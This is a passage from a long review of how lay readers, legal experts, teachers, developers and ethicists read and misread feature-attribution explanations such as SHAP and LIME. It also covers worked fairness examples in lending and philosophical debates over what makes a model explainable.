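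This is weak evidence against the earlier finding. The study had so few participants that the researchers did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. They recruited lab-mates, classmates and family members, most of whom had a background in science or engineering. Participants rated their own confidence and an interviewer marked their answers on a different scale, so a lenient interviewer could produce the same result.

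The two studies also set different tasks. Chromik and colleagues had people predict the model's output for new borrowers from memory of what they had explored, while Ngai and colleagues had people explain what was on the screen and describe the effects of inputs they had just been changing. A reader could easily underestimate how well she understands the display while overestimating how well she understands the model behind it. The newer study therefore neither confirms nor refutes the older one, although it suggests that overconfidence is not inevitable.

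### Distortion by the display

Besides drawing wrong conclusions from scores they have read correctly, readers may misread the scores themselves when these are shown as coloured text. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 sentences from online reviews, with the words shaded in varying strengths of red. The workers believed that the shading explained how an AI system had judged whether a review was positive or negative. They rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7, giving 7,500 ratings in total.

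Schuff and colleagues had assigned the shades at random, so a word's colour was the only information about its importance. Any other influence on the ratings had to come from the reader or the display. The researchers used a statistical model to separate the effect of colour from those of nine other properties.

Colour had by far the largest effect, so people mostly read the explanation as intended. But five other factors also made a significant difference. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area, and then declined. The same shade got a lower rating in a longer sentence, or if other words in the sentence were redder. Ratings drifted upwards as people worked through the 150 sentences. Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning also got higher ratings.

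Some people treated the palest words as if they had no shading. One gave a faintly shaded surname the lowest rating and commented that the AI had probably not even noticed it. But the scores are continuous, so a very pale word is only slightly less important than a pale one.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment twice. In one repeat, 25 German speakers rated words in German sentences that an AI system was supposedly checking for factual accuracy. In the other, 60 people rated English reviews whose colours came from a real attribution method, integrated gradients. Word length was the only property besides colour that had a significant effect every time. The effects of sentence length and the drift over time reappeared in German but not with integrated gradients, and capital letters mattered only in German. The word-length effect is therefore much better established than the others.

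The 60 people in the last experiment also tested two remedies. One replaced the colours with a small bar for each word. All the bars had the same width, regardless of word length, and each had a fixed top and bottom to judge its height against. With bars, the word-length effect disappeared.

The other remedy kept the colours but adjusted them. Schuff and colleagues used their first experiment to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made the overrated words paler and the underrated words redder. This removed the drift over time but produced a new distortion related to word length. Neither remedy removed most of the other effects. People shown bars still judged each word relative to its neighbours, although the researchers had expected bars to prevent this.

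Bars seem a better choice than adjusted colours, partly because they dealt with the most consistent distortion. Adjusted colours also no longer match the scores, so a reader who judges colours accurately would get the scores wrong. The adjustment is based on the average errors of one group of readers, and another group may make different errors.

A follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), found that the colour of one word can change how important the next word seems. The researchers used sentences from Wikipedia and the same kind of question, and analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw colours based on SHAP values. They focused mainly on phrases such as "New York", where a reader may find it hard to think about "York" separately from "New".

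When words were coloured at random, readers rated a word in a phrase as more important if the word to its left was redder and less important if that neighbour was paler, as long as the rated word's own shade was neither very pale nor very deep. Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect, so a word looked less important next to an unrelated word in deep red. When the colours showed SHAP values, neighbours still influenced the ratings, but the effects inside phrases came from the word on the right. Jacovi and colleagues claim only to show that such influences exist in one common setting, and because the pattern changed with the colouring, it is too early to try to correct for it. They replicated the word-length effect with both kinds of colouring.

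The reader may not be at fault here. People understand "New York" as a single name, but the explanation scores "New" and "York" separately. Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should score individual words at all.

Bars can also confuse readers when the type of chart is unfamiliar. In the diabetes study, several participants struggled with the waterfall chart. One said it "does make sense, but not at first glance", and another thought it would not help the average person. They preferred the plain bar chart that compared the patient's risk with the population average. Some were also unsure what the risk percentage meant, because the screen did not say whether it was the risk of having diabetes now or of developing it later, or within how many years. Without that information, even participants who read every step of the waterfall chart correctly could not have said what risk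 it was breaking down.

### When an explanation contradicts expectations

Readers have their own idea of what ought to matter, and they don't always set it aside when the explanation differs from it. In the first coloured-text experiment, one participant had to rate a full stop that was shaded red. The participant acknowledged that the AI had marked it, but could not see why a full stop would be important and gave it a 3. The higher ratings for words such as "amazing" probably have the same cause. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people partly answered the easier question of how important the word would be to themselves.

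Readers who tone down the absurd parts of an explanation could defeat its purpose. If a model really did rely on full stops, for example, they might miss the fault.

Others react by distrusting the system. In the diabetes study, one participant lowered the patient's weight and saw the estimated risk go up. Another found that smoking made no difference to the estimate. Both said these results made them trust the interface less.

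Their suspicion was reasonable, although they had no way of knowing why. The interface changed the patient's weight but left related measurements, such as cholesterol, unchanged. Ngai and colleagues point out that this can produce patients unlike any in the model's training data, for whom its estimates are unreliable. The surprising result may therefore have been weak evidence about diabetes, or even about the model's estimates for real patients.

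A third participant who noticed the odd effect of weight wondered whether it was true and planned to look it up. The effect was one model's response to an altered set of numbers, so no medical source could have confirmed or refuted it.

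## Do lawyers, policy staff and machine-learning practitioners read attributions better?

Most evidence on how professionals read attribution scores comes from people other than ethicists and policymakers. Amarasinghe and colleagues (2020) noted that user studies of explanation methods mostly used research settings such as Mechanical Turk, and studies closer to public policy still draw their participants from related professions. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts what they thought of several explanations for a refused loan. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested people who worked in schools and property on tasks with right answers. Okeson and colleagues interviewed machine-learning developers, and in *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) interviewed two visualisation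 experts and a meteorologist.

None of these four studies set out to recruit civil servants, regulators, auditors or ethics reviewers, and none put the same questions to lay people. They can therefore show that professionals have trouble with attributions, but not whether professionals have less trouble than lay people.

### How hard professionals find the charts

State and colleagues contacted about thirty experts on European data-protection law, most of them through their own professional network. They received nine usable questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each. Most participants were academics.

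The participants acted as a bank's in-house legal adviser. The bank's random forest model had refused credit to two customers it rated as high risk. The rating was right for one and wrong for the other. For each customer, participants saw a global SHAP plot and two of three types of local explanation: SHAP plots, a table of counterfactuals, or a pair of if-then rules. Eight of the nine participants saw the local SHAP plots, which came in pairs, one plot for each possible outcome.

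Participants' opinions of the local SHAP plots ranged from "somewhat useful" to "uninformative" and "too difficult for me". One participant thought the plots made the model understandable, while two thought they might mislead people. One suggested that plain written text would suit an average bank customer better. Still, when asked to rate the plots, most said they had helped them understand the decision to some extent, although they still had questions. The interviewees also found the explanations hard, and one said this was true for "even me, who has read a paper or two".

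State and colleagues did not test whether anyone read a plot correctly, so these are opinions. The lawyers seem to have been warier than the lay readers in the disease-risk experiment, who found a bar chart relatively easy and then read too much into it. Their wariness may have little to do with legal training, since two SHAP plots for each customer are harder to take in than one plain bar chart.

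Bell and colleagues tested 168 people in each of two online studies. Participants in the first study worked in primary or secondary education and saw a model that predicted which pupils would fail their final year, so that a school could offer tutoring to a quarter of them. Participants in the second worked in property rental and leasing and saw a model that predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect. Teachers are a reasonable stand-in for the people who would use the first model, but letting agents are a poorer one for tax assessors.

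All participants first read a description of the system that included a global ranking of its features. Each then used two versions of the system in random order, one with a random forest and one with a simpler model. The forest came either with SHAP charts for individual cases or with no further explanation. The simpler model was either a decision tree, shown as a diagram, or a linear regression, shown as a formula.

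In the first task, participants saw a pupil or a house and predicted the model's output. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the simpler models and the forests, although many people would expect the simpler models to be easier to predict. SHAP charts had no consistent effect. The property workers did best with the charts, while the education workers did best with the forest that came without them.

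The education workers also rated how confusing each system was on a scale from 1 to 5. In the table, "confused" means that a person's average rating was 4 or higher.

| What they saw besides the global ranking | Confused |
|---|---|
| Random forest, nothing more | 14 of 69 (20%) |
| Random forest, SHAP charts | 35 of 91 (38%) |
| Decision tree, diagram | 22 of 83 (27%) |
| Linear regression, formula | 41 of 77 (53%) |

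The share of confused readers was almost twice as high with SHAP charts as without them. Confused participants were much worse at predicting the output, except when they saw the forest with no further explanation, where they did well. Bell and colleagues think the extra information overloaded people. That is plausible, but confusion may not have caused the poor predictions. Someone uncomfortable with numbers might both feel confused and predict badly. The figures in the table are stronger evidence because each person saw a randomly assigned version.

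The lack of a significant difference between simple and complex models doesn't prove that people understand them equally well. The participants also spent only nine or ten minutes on the whole survey and had no real pupil or taxpayer to think about. A school about to adopt such a system could give its staff more time, and they would have more reason to concentrate.

### Mistaking one case for all cases

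The second task in the same studies shows that professionals can answer correctly using a chart that doesn't support the answer. Participants saw one pupil's details and the model's output, then had to name the feature that mattered most to the system overall. They did best with the linear formula or the SHAP charts, but a SHAP chart for one pupil doesn't show which feature matters most across all pupils.

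The feature with the longest bar was almost always also the most important one overall, so a teacher who mistook one pupil's chart for a description of the whole model would still have got full marks. The teacher would have discovered the mistake only with a pupil whose longest bar belonged to a different feature.

Some participants thought the question was about the individual pupil or house, and Bell and colleagues doubt the question was a robust measure of global understanding. They believe this misunderstanding made scores too low. With the SHAP charts, it could just as well have made them too high, because both readings of the question usually had the same answer.

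People did worst on this task with the decision tree. They tended to choose the feature at the top of the diagram or at the end of a branch, even when it was not the most important, and even though they had already seen a ranking that contained the right answer. An accurate diagram of a simple model can still mislead people about which feature matters most.

The legal experts distinguished more clearly between one case and many. They complained that the global SHAP plot gave them no information about the customer they were considering, and most preferred local explanations, although two interviewees wanted both kinds. One of them suspected that the global plot was misleading, apparently because it suggested that moving money from a savings account to a checking account would improve a customer's chances, which the expert doubted.

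The expert's doubt was sensible, but an average of SHAP scores doesn't show what would happen if a customer moved her money. The expert read advice into the plot, found the advice implausible, and blamed the plot. A reader who knew less about banking might have made the same inference and followed the advice.

Developers rely on global plots too. Okeson and colleagues first interviewed ten developers with one to seven years of experience in machine learning, nine of whom had used SHAP. All ten had used the standard ranking of features by average score size. They used it to check whether a model made sense, decide which features to examine more closely, and tell other people what the model had learned.

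They knew the ranking had weaknesses. One called it a "somewhat arbitrary way to do things" but thought it could at least show whether a model relied on reasonable features. Others pointed out that an average can hide a feature that is rare but has a large effect when it occurs.

This knowledge did not always affect how they read a ranking. When seven of the ten tried the side-by-side rankings mentioned earlier, they first saw the standard ranking with plots of each feature's scores for every person in the data. The plots showed that some features mattered more for some people than for others, but most of the developers still described the model by the few features at the top. They expressed doubts only after seeing the other three rankings. One developer, who was studying both medicine and machine learning, said the extra rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals" about each feature's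 importance.

This matters to policymakers, who may see only the ranking and not the reservations that came up in these interviews.

### Doubting the scores themselves

Technical training may not stop people from trusting the scores too much. Okeson and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which even experienced developers tended to misuse interpretability tools and trust them too much.

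Three of the seven developers looked for features near the top of all four rankings and became more confident when the rankings agreed. One became surer that age was the most important thing the model had learned. But all four rankings summarised the same SHAP scores, so if those scores had come from an unsuitable reference or a poor approximation, every ranking would have had the same fault. Agreement is useful for showing that a feature matters under several ways of summarising the scores, but it does not show that the scores are right.

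Five of the seven also looked into disagreements, which was more productive. One developer had listed capital gain as an influential feature because it was third in the standard ranking. After seeing it lower in another ranking, the developer worked out that a few extreme cases had pulled up its average.

Comparing different attribution methods is a better check than comparing summaries of one method. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues built a display for this that places two versions of SHAP and LIME side by side for the same random forest. Each row is a feature and each column is a range of its values. The colour shows whether, on average, values in that range raise or lower the chance of a given outcome. Squares on top of the colours show how many of the forest's if-then rules involve that range.

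On public credit data, the display revealed a disagreement that a lender might find hard to settle. LIME and one version of SHAP, TreeSHAP, both showed that having no checking account lowered the predicted risk, while the other version, KernelSHAP, showed almost no effect. The forest may really have learned this odd pattern, and the if-then rules extracted from it also linked having no checking account to lower risk. A lender might well side with KernelSHAP anyway, because it seems odd that a customer without an account should be a safer risk, but that would be a judgement about whether the pattern is plausible, not about whether the forest learned it.

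Kathirgamanathan and colleagues warn that agreement between methods doesn't show that a model is correct, fair or causally valid. In the bank's case, all three methods might agree that applying at three in the morning lowered the applicant's score by 20 points, but the model would still be bad.

The two visualisation experts and the meteorologist used the display with a forest trained on weather data to sort events by whether cloud ice appeared in a weather simulation, in real observations, or in both. Each expert thought aloud while using the display and then rated several statements. All three agreed that they could identify the features driving the predictions and that the display would help them avoid trusting a model too much. Only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure.

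That pattern fits the limits of attribution scores, which list influential features but don't show how they work together. However, the sessions are weak evidence of how well the participants read attributions. They began with tasks meant to confirm that the participants understood the display, but Kathirgamanathan and colleagues do not report how many answers were correct. The sessions also included no other display for comparison, and people who expect a tool to protect them from overtrust can be wrong.

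The meteorologist, who knew less about explanation methods than the other two, found it harder to relate the rules to the attribution scores. The size of a square in the display shows only how many rules mention a feature, though a large square can look like a strong effect. A decision tree can use a feature in a late branch that very few cases reach, and the rules from that branch count as much as any others. The minimum height of an event, for example, had large squares and mostly pale colours, so the forest used it often, but it didn't push predictions strongly towards any one outcome. Understanding this requires knowing how decision trees work, which expertise about clouds doesn't provide. The study had only one meteorologist, though, so the difficulty may have had other causes.

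The evidence that Bell and colleagues mention about doctors is also about preference. They write that doctors prefer to use systems that come with explanations, but this does not show whether doctors interpret those explanations correctly.

### What knowledge of the subject adds

Someone who knows the subject can tell what a feature means and whether its values are possible. One developer whom Okeson and colleagues interviewed, a doctoral student who worked with medical data, noticed a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20. The student thought this was unrealistic and concluded that the values were either missing or entered incorrectly. The extra rankings had drawn attention to blood pressure, but they could not have shown that the values were implausible. An auditor who knew only about machine learning might have correctly explained how the model used the values without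 questioning them.

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe how an expert might also decide what to do about a prediction. Suppose their police model flags an officer mainly because of the calls the officer has recently attended. A supervisor could look at the records, see that the officer has been sent to one high-stress incident after another, and assign quieter duties for a while. She can use the attribution to decide where to look, but she has to know from elsewhere that stressful calls might lead to misconduct.

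They also hope that experts can use explanations to spot wrong predictions. Their example is a model that selects homes for inspection for lead hazards. If 5% of all homes have a hazard and 30% of the homes it selects do, the model is six times better than choosing at random, but 70% of its selections are still wrong. An inspector who saw that the model had selected a home for seemingly irrelevant reasons could visit another one instead.

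This is a reasonable hope, but it rests on experience with many projects rather than on a test. It would also be easy to test badly. Because 70% of the homes on the model's list have no hazard, an inspector who crossed homes off without looking at any explanation would be right 70% of the time. To show that the explanations helped, a study would have to compare inspectors who saw them with inspectors who made the same decisions without them, and count the hazards each group missed.

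Overriding a model because the features in its explanation look irrelevant is also risky. The attribution may be wrong while the prediction is right, or the feature may be informative in a way the inspector has not thought of. She can use her expertise to notice that something is odd, but she needs someone who can examine the data, the model and the explanation to find out where the oddity comes from.

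Subject knowledge does not tell a reader what reference an attribution uses. The legal experts asked for information missing from the SHAP plots: the data used to train the model, the percentage at which it classed a customer as high-risk, the weight of each feature in the result, and the customer's own characteristics. Any of these would help someone check a decision. But in the answers that State and colleagues report, nobody asked whom the bank had compared the customer with. Even with everything on that list, a lawyer could not tell whether the loan applicant's −11 was relative to all applicants or only to approved ones.

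The experts had no particular reason to question the scores either, because the questionnaire told them to assume that the bank's explanations were true to its model. State and colleagues conclude that the experts were generally well informed about explainability but may have had gaps in their knowledge of the technical properties of explanations. That seems a fair reading of the answers, and such gaps are probably at least as common among ethicists who do not specialise in explainability.

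### Contesting a decision without understanding the chart

Some of the legal experts thought a customer could use the local SHAP plots even if she didn't understand them. One wrote that customers would "know where to further inquire". Another thought they could "contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". The right to contest an automated decision was the main legal protection State and colleagues had in mind when they designed the study.

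The loan applicant, for example, could use her chart as a list of data to check, and she is the person best placed to check it. If the chart has a bar for missed payments and she has never missed one, she can tell the bank that its records are wrong. She can do this without knowing what −9 means or how it was calculated.

A notice that names only two reasons may omit the record most worth correcting, as in the example from Shanklin and colleagues. If all the applicant's records are correct, she would have to argue instead that the bank should not have used this information or should have given it less weight. The chart gives her little support for either argument.

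In their ratings, the experts were evenly divided on whether local SHAP plots let a customer contest a decision effectively, and many chose the neutral answer. They were much more negative about using the plots to verify that a decision was lawful and fair. They rated counterfactuals slightly higher. A small majority considered them suitable for contesting a decision, but the experts did not think they could establish lawfulness or fairness either. One expert wrote that a counterfactual would probably please a customer by telling her how to improve her creditworthiness, but that it had not helped assess the risk of discrimination.

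Whether the bank had been right or wrong about the customer made little difference to their answers. One explained that people need to know how the model works whatever the outcome. The plots could not have shown the bank's mistake, because they describe how the model reached its output, not whether the customer would have repaid.

Two interviewees wanted the bank to justify the decision by giving reasons why it was acceptable, not just explain how the model had produced it. One remarked that most of the explanations did not contain the kinds of argument a person would want to make. A contrasting comment was that explanations are usually meant to help people understand causes, not to establish whether a decision is lawful. A more practical view was that a lawyer would mainly want an efficient procedure for challenging the decision, whether or not anyone could understand the rules behind it.

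## What must an ethicist or policymaker add before an attribution supports a judgement?

The lawyers wanted the bank to justify its decision, but no attribution method calculates a justification. Suppose an ethicist reads "income, −11" on the loan applicant's chart and concludes that the refusal was unfair. She may be right, but she needs to know six things that aren't on the chart before the number supports her conclusion.

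| What she needs to know | Who can tell her |
|---|---|
| Which output the 11 points belong to, and whom the bank compared the applicant with | The bank |
| Whether the score is faithful to the model | Someone who can run the model |
| What "income" records | Whoever collected the data, and the applicant |
| Whether low income itself makes people default | A researcher with repayment data and an account of causes |
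| Whether the bank treats other applicants the same way | An auditor with the outputs for many cases |
| Whether it is wrong to refuse a loan on this ground | Ethicists, by argument; legislators and regulators, by making rules |

Some complaints do not need all six. If the bank's file gives only half the applicant's real income, she can object to the mistake without discussing what causes default or how the bank treats other people. A complaint that the bank is unfair to people on low incomes needs all six, including the reference, because a different reference would have put missed payments at the top of the chart.

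### What a feature records and why it matters

A reader can fail to understand a feature in two ways. *Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022) illustrates both with a system that predicts traffic jams from street cameras. Suppose the system predicts a jam at a certain junction whenever a certain set of pixels shows activity. If the pixels are scattered over several cameras, nobody can relate them to anything in the city. If they show a car park in another district, people know what the pixels record but not why it should matter to the junction. The rule makes sense to someone who knows how traffic flows only if the pixels show the turn-off towards the junction.

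Like the scattered pixels, "V217" meant nothing to the applicant until the bank translated it into "hour of application". She can now recognise the feature, but as with the car park, translation can't explain why it matters. She needs someone who knows about lending to find out why the hour was linked to default in the old records, if there was any reason at all.

A familiar feature name can also be misleading. "Income" might mean earnings before or after tax, and it might leave out a partner's earnings. It might also be recorded as zero because the applicant left a box blank, in which case the software would give her the same bar as someone who earns nothing.

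The ethicist also needs a view about causes. Suppose people on low incomes default more often mainly because many have employers who pay late. The bank could then lend to them more safely by moving the due date, so a refusal would be harder to defend than if they could not afford the repayments at all. An attribution score would be the same in both cases. *Explainable AI in healthcare* says that in medicine, too, many of the people who want explanations want causal ones, which the methods often cannot provide. It still considers the methods good tools for description.

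An ethicist or policymaker must still decide which grounds for refusal are acceptable. The philosopher Robbins has argued that anyone who can do this doesn't need machine learning, because they could write the acceptable considerations into an ordinary program. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies that people can often judge a decision without being able to state rules for making it. For example, they can tell a good driver from a bad one but could not write down everything a good driver does. The reply seems right for clear cases. An ethicist can see that surname length is a bad reason to refuse a loan, although she could not write a formula for lending. The reply is less helpful for a feature such as postcode, which she may be unable to judge until she has seen how its use affects people.

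### A score of zero for a group that does worse

Consider a lender whose model uses only postcodes. It gives everyone in postcode X a score of 40 and everyone in postcode Y a score of 60. The lender also records whether each applicant belongs to group A or group B, but the model ignores this. The two groups are equally large, and 80% of group A live in X, compared with 20% of group B. The average scores are

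$$\text{group A: } 0.8 \times 40 + 0.2 \times 60 = 44,$$

$$\text{group B: } 0.2 \times 40 + 0.8 \times 60 = 56.$$

The average score across all applicants, used here as the reference, is 50. Interventional SHAP, which changes one input and leaves correlated inputs alone, gives every resident of X an attribution of −10 for postcode and 0 for group membership. The zero is correct, since the model returns the same output for the same postcode regardless of group. But a policymaker would be wrong to conclude from it that the two groups fare equally well, because their average scores differ by 12 points. If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 50, it approves 20% of group A and 80% of group B.

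Conditional SHAP, which respects the correlation between the features, gives group membership a score of its own.

| Applicant | Output | Postcode, interventional | Membership, interventional | Postcode, conditional | Membership, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, postcode X | 40 | −10 | 0 | −7 | −3 |
| Group B, postcode X | 40 | −10 | 0 | −13 | +3 |
| Group A, postcode Y | 60 | +10 | 0 | +13 | −3 |
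| Group B, postcode Y | 60 | +10 | 0 | +7 | +3 |

These scores at least show that membership and outcome are connected. However, they show a difference of 6 points between the groups, when the actual difference is 12. They also give two residents of Y opposite scores for membership, although the model treats them identically.

The simplest way to find the gap is to compare the groups' average outputs, which requires no attribution. An auditor can do this with the lender's outputs and a record of who belongs to which group, without knowing how the model works.

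Even then, she has found only a difference, which may or may not be unjust. Suppose residents of X default more often than residents of Y, whichever group they belong to. The lender then has a reason for its scores, though people may still disagree about whether it should act on that reason when the burden falls mostly on one group. Suppose instead that nearly all the defaults in X come from a few streets around a closed factory, where hardly any members of group A live. The model then takes points from most of group A because of other people's defaults. The attribution scores, the two averages and the approval rates are the same in both cases, so she needs repayment records and some knowledge of the district to tell them apart.

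### A protected feature with a score

A *protected feature* is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which anti-discrimination rules restrict unequal treatment. A nonzero score for such a feature does not prove discrimination either, though many readers will take it as proof. In the table, for example, the conditional method gave membership a score of −3 in a model that never used it.

The model may also use the feature to correct an error somewhere else. Suppose a lender's credit records leave out rent payments, and most members of group A rent, so the records understate their reliability by an average of 12 points. If the model adds 12 points for every member of A, it brings them level, on average, with members of group B who are equally likely to repay. If half of the reference applicants belong to each group, interventional SHAP then gives membership an attribution of +6 for members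 of A and −6 for members of B. A refused applicant from B might read "group membership, −6" as a penalty for belonging to the wrong group, although it comes from this correction. Removing the feature would bring every membership attribution to zero, but it would leave members of A an average of 12 points below equally reliable members of B.

The applicant from group B could still have a fair complaint. A member of A who owns her home gets 12 points she does not need, and some people think a lender should not consider group membership for any purpose. Each objection depends on a view of fairness that the lender's critics would have to argue for.

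A nonzero exact interventional attribution shows that the model responds to the feature, which is a good reason to investigate. An investigator would then want to know what the model would output without the feature and how often people with the same model score repay in each group.

### From a bar to something she can do

Whether a refusal seems fair often depends on whether the applicant could have avoided it. A reader of a chart may assume that she could, because "income" and "missed payments" sound like things a person controls. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) examined what such an assumption depends on. They studied counterfactual explanations and American lenders' notices of principal reasons, both of which highlight only a few features.

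One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to an action. Suppose an applicant would qualify with $5,000 more income or with six more months in her job. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, she might as well wait. An applicant who needs the money now and can move to a better-paid job at once may prefer to change jobs. But if the bank tells her only to raise her income and reduce her debt, she may do this without knowing that the model also counts length of employment.

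Another assumption is that the lender can use its training data to compare changes in different features. One lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the same job, while a competitor's might make it $10,000, so the two would recommend different changes to the same person. SHAP avoids part of this problem by expressing every score in points of output, but it doesn't show how much effort a point takes the applicant. An eleven-point change from income might take her years of evening work, while someone with a generous employer might need only a single phone call.

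The lender also has to assume that nothing else in the applicant's life depends on the same features. Barocas and colleagues give the example of someone considering a new job for its better health insurance. He would be unlikely to stay in his current job just because a lender told him his length of employment was too short.

Finally, advice based on a highlighted feature depends on assumptions about the model that may not hold. The bank may retrain the model before the applicant has finished making the change. Length of employment, like the number of open accounts, may help only up to a point. The outcome may also be more than a yes or no. For example, a borrower who wants a loan only at a low rate learns little from advice on how to qualify for an expensive one.

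Barocas and colleagues warn that because counterfactual explanations pick out the features that are easiest to change, they might conceal that a decision depended largely on something like race. Suppose a lender deducts 20 points from every member of group A and approves applicants who score at least 50. A member of A who scored 45 might receive a letter saying that a slightly higher income would have been enough. The letter is true and she can act on it, but it doesn't reveal that a member of B with the same details would have scored 65. An attribution chart would serve her better, because interventional SHAP, with equal numbers from each group in the reference, would attribute −10 points to her membership of A.

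She would see that score only if the lender chose to include it. Barocas and colleagues stress how much power this choice gives the lender. It could, for example, explain how to qualify for the interest rate that earns it the most. To tailor the suggested changes to an applicant, the lender would have to learn about her health, family and plans, which she may not want to share. If the lender let her try out as many changes as she liked, she might learn enough to reconstruct the model.

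They recommend that lenders at least disclose how they generate their explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the one lawyers owe their clients, and studying what people do after reading an explanation. Disclosure would help an ethicist most directly, since she could check whether the lender left out features because they were unimportant or because the applicant could not change them.

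### What different policy roles need

A caseworker may be interested in little besides one applicant's chart, which is of no interest to an official deciding whether to adopt the model. Amarasinghe and colleagues identified what each group involved with a public-policy model would use an explanation for. The table lists these groups' judgements alongside the information that attribution scores leave out.

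| Who | Judgement | What they need besides scores |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker or regulator | Is the model reasonable enough to use? | Patterns across many cases, in terms they know from their field |
| Caseworker | Is this prediction reliable? | How the case compares with the training data, and what the model does with similar cases |
| Caseworker | What help should we offer? | What others tried with similar people, and knowledge of causes |
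| Affected person | Should I appeal, or change something? | Reasons in everyday terms, and changes that are possible |

An attribution score may not be enough to decide what help to offer. A school's model may correctly identify a pupil who is unlikely to graduate on time and give a large score to "absences". The school can start there, but a teacher still has to find out why the pupil is absent. The pupil might be struggling with one subject, being bullied, missing buses or looking after a relative, and each problem calls for a different response.

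In one mental-health project that Amarasinghe and colleagues describe, staff could reach only 200 people at a time. If places go to the 200 people with the highest risk scores, a person could lose her place because someone else's situation got worse, even if her own score stayed the same. An attribution that compares her with the average person does not show why she got a place and the 201st person did not.

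In 2020, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no well-designed user study that had validated an explanation method for any of these purposes. They argued that a proper test should use a real policy problem, real data and the system's intended users, and should measure whether outcomes improve rather than whether users like the explanations. The later study of teachers and letting agents did not measure whether any pupil received better help.

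### Explanations as useful simplifications

Some critics see no point in adding premises to an attribution because they consider the attribution itself a fiction. LIME's weighted sum, for example, works differently from the model it explains and sometimes gives a different answer. Writing about health care in 2021, Babic and colleagues called what people get from such explanations "ersatz understanding".

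Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalisation objection. He accepts that the explanation works differently from the model and is not perfectly faithful, but argues that this does not stop it from giving people significant understanding. Scientists routinely use models that contain deliberate falsehoods. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they did not interact, yet students who learn it understand gases better than before. A model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, and still shows how sharing can benefit the bats in the long run.

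Fleisher thinks LIME simplifies in the same ways. It is simple enough for people to grasp, concentrates on small changes near one case, and sets minor influences to zero, which signals that they make no important difference. He compares this with the gas law, which sets molecular interaction to zero so that a competent user knows she can ignore it.

This is a good answer to the claim that simplified explanations are worthless in principle, but the lender that uses postcodes shows that it settles little for an ethicist. The zero for group membership is accurate rather than simplified, because membership makes no difference to the model's output once the postcode is fixed. The reader goes wrong by applying a true statement about the model to the lives of the two groups. People who use the gas law have also learned the conditions under which it works, while a refused applicant or a busy official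 has usually had no comparable training in reading attributions.

Fleisher sets a stricter standard for a *normative explanation*, one that gives a person the moral reasons for how somebody has treated her. The reasons must be true, and she must be in a position to understand them. If a bank tells an applicant it refused her a loan because of her low income, but it based the refusal on something else, it has failed to respect her right to an explanation. A simplification that is harmless elsewhere can also fail this standard. An applicant who missed the cut-off by one point may have lost that point because of a feature so minor that the chart leaves it out. The omission hardly matters to a developer who wants to know roughly how the model works, but it could hide from the applicant the reason she was refused.

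He also concedes that current methods may not often deserve the comparison with good science, since they can give conflicting explanations of the same output and some can be deliberately manipulated. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also notes that science has not traditionally demanded strict fidelity to the truth, and asks how to separate idealisations from deceptive explanations. A policymaker needs some way to tell them apart, because a dishonest lender could also call its omissions simplifications.

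### An explanation for whom, and for what?

Nyrup and Robinson think it makes no sense to ask whether a model is explainable without naming an audience and a purpose. On their account, a model is explainable to an audience to the extent that somebody can give those people the information they need to draw the right inferences for that purpose. Anyone who claims a system is explainable should therefore be able to say who needs to understand it and why, what those people must be able to infer, what information they need for that, and who will provide it.

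These questions are useful for judging the applicant's chart. A developer looking for a strange feature in the data can infer what she needs from the bars, but an ethicist cannot tell from them whether equally reliable people from two groups get the same score. For the ethicist's purpose, the chart is a poor explanation, however clear it is. A policymaker could ask the same questions of a supplier that advertises its product as "explainable".

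Nyrup and Robinson consider a hospital model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will recover consciousness. It was 88% accurate on patients who were not in its training data. Its developers considered it interpretable because it was a weighted sum of only nine inputs, which represented the brain in terms neuroscientists already used. Nyrup and Robinson agree that it is highly explainable to neuroscientists who want to do further research. But they treat a hospital's decision to use the model and a doctor's reasoning about a patient as separate purposes, each with its own requirements.

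One worry is that almost anything could count as a good explanation if somebody picks a convenient purpose. Nyrup and Robinson admit that the positions of the stars might do if the only aim were to help a patient's relatives tell a coherent story, and the relatives believed in astrology. They reply that people nearly always want the story to be true as well, and that critics can attack the purpose itself as paternalistic or manipulative. Similarly, a bank could say that its chart exists to reassure customers, and an ethicist could answer that reassurance is the wrong aim. Having that disagreement in the open would be a gain, but Nyrup and Robinson acknowledge that their framework does not resolve it. The framework also gives the ethicist no way to make the bank act on the objection.

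### Doing without the explanation

Sometimes people can learn what they want to know without any explanation of the model. Nyrup and Robinson mention a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The doctors wanted to know what data the tool used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. They did not ask for the cause of each case, because the treatment would be the same.

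Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, summarises a general argument that the philosopher Maya Krishnan made in 2020. She argues that people who worry about discrimination can find it by comparing outcomes between groups, and that developers can then correct it with techniques that do not require an explainable model. In her view, people who want to know whether they are justified in relying on a system can look at how reliable it is.

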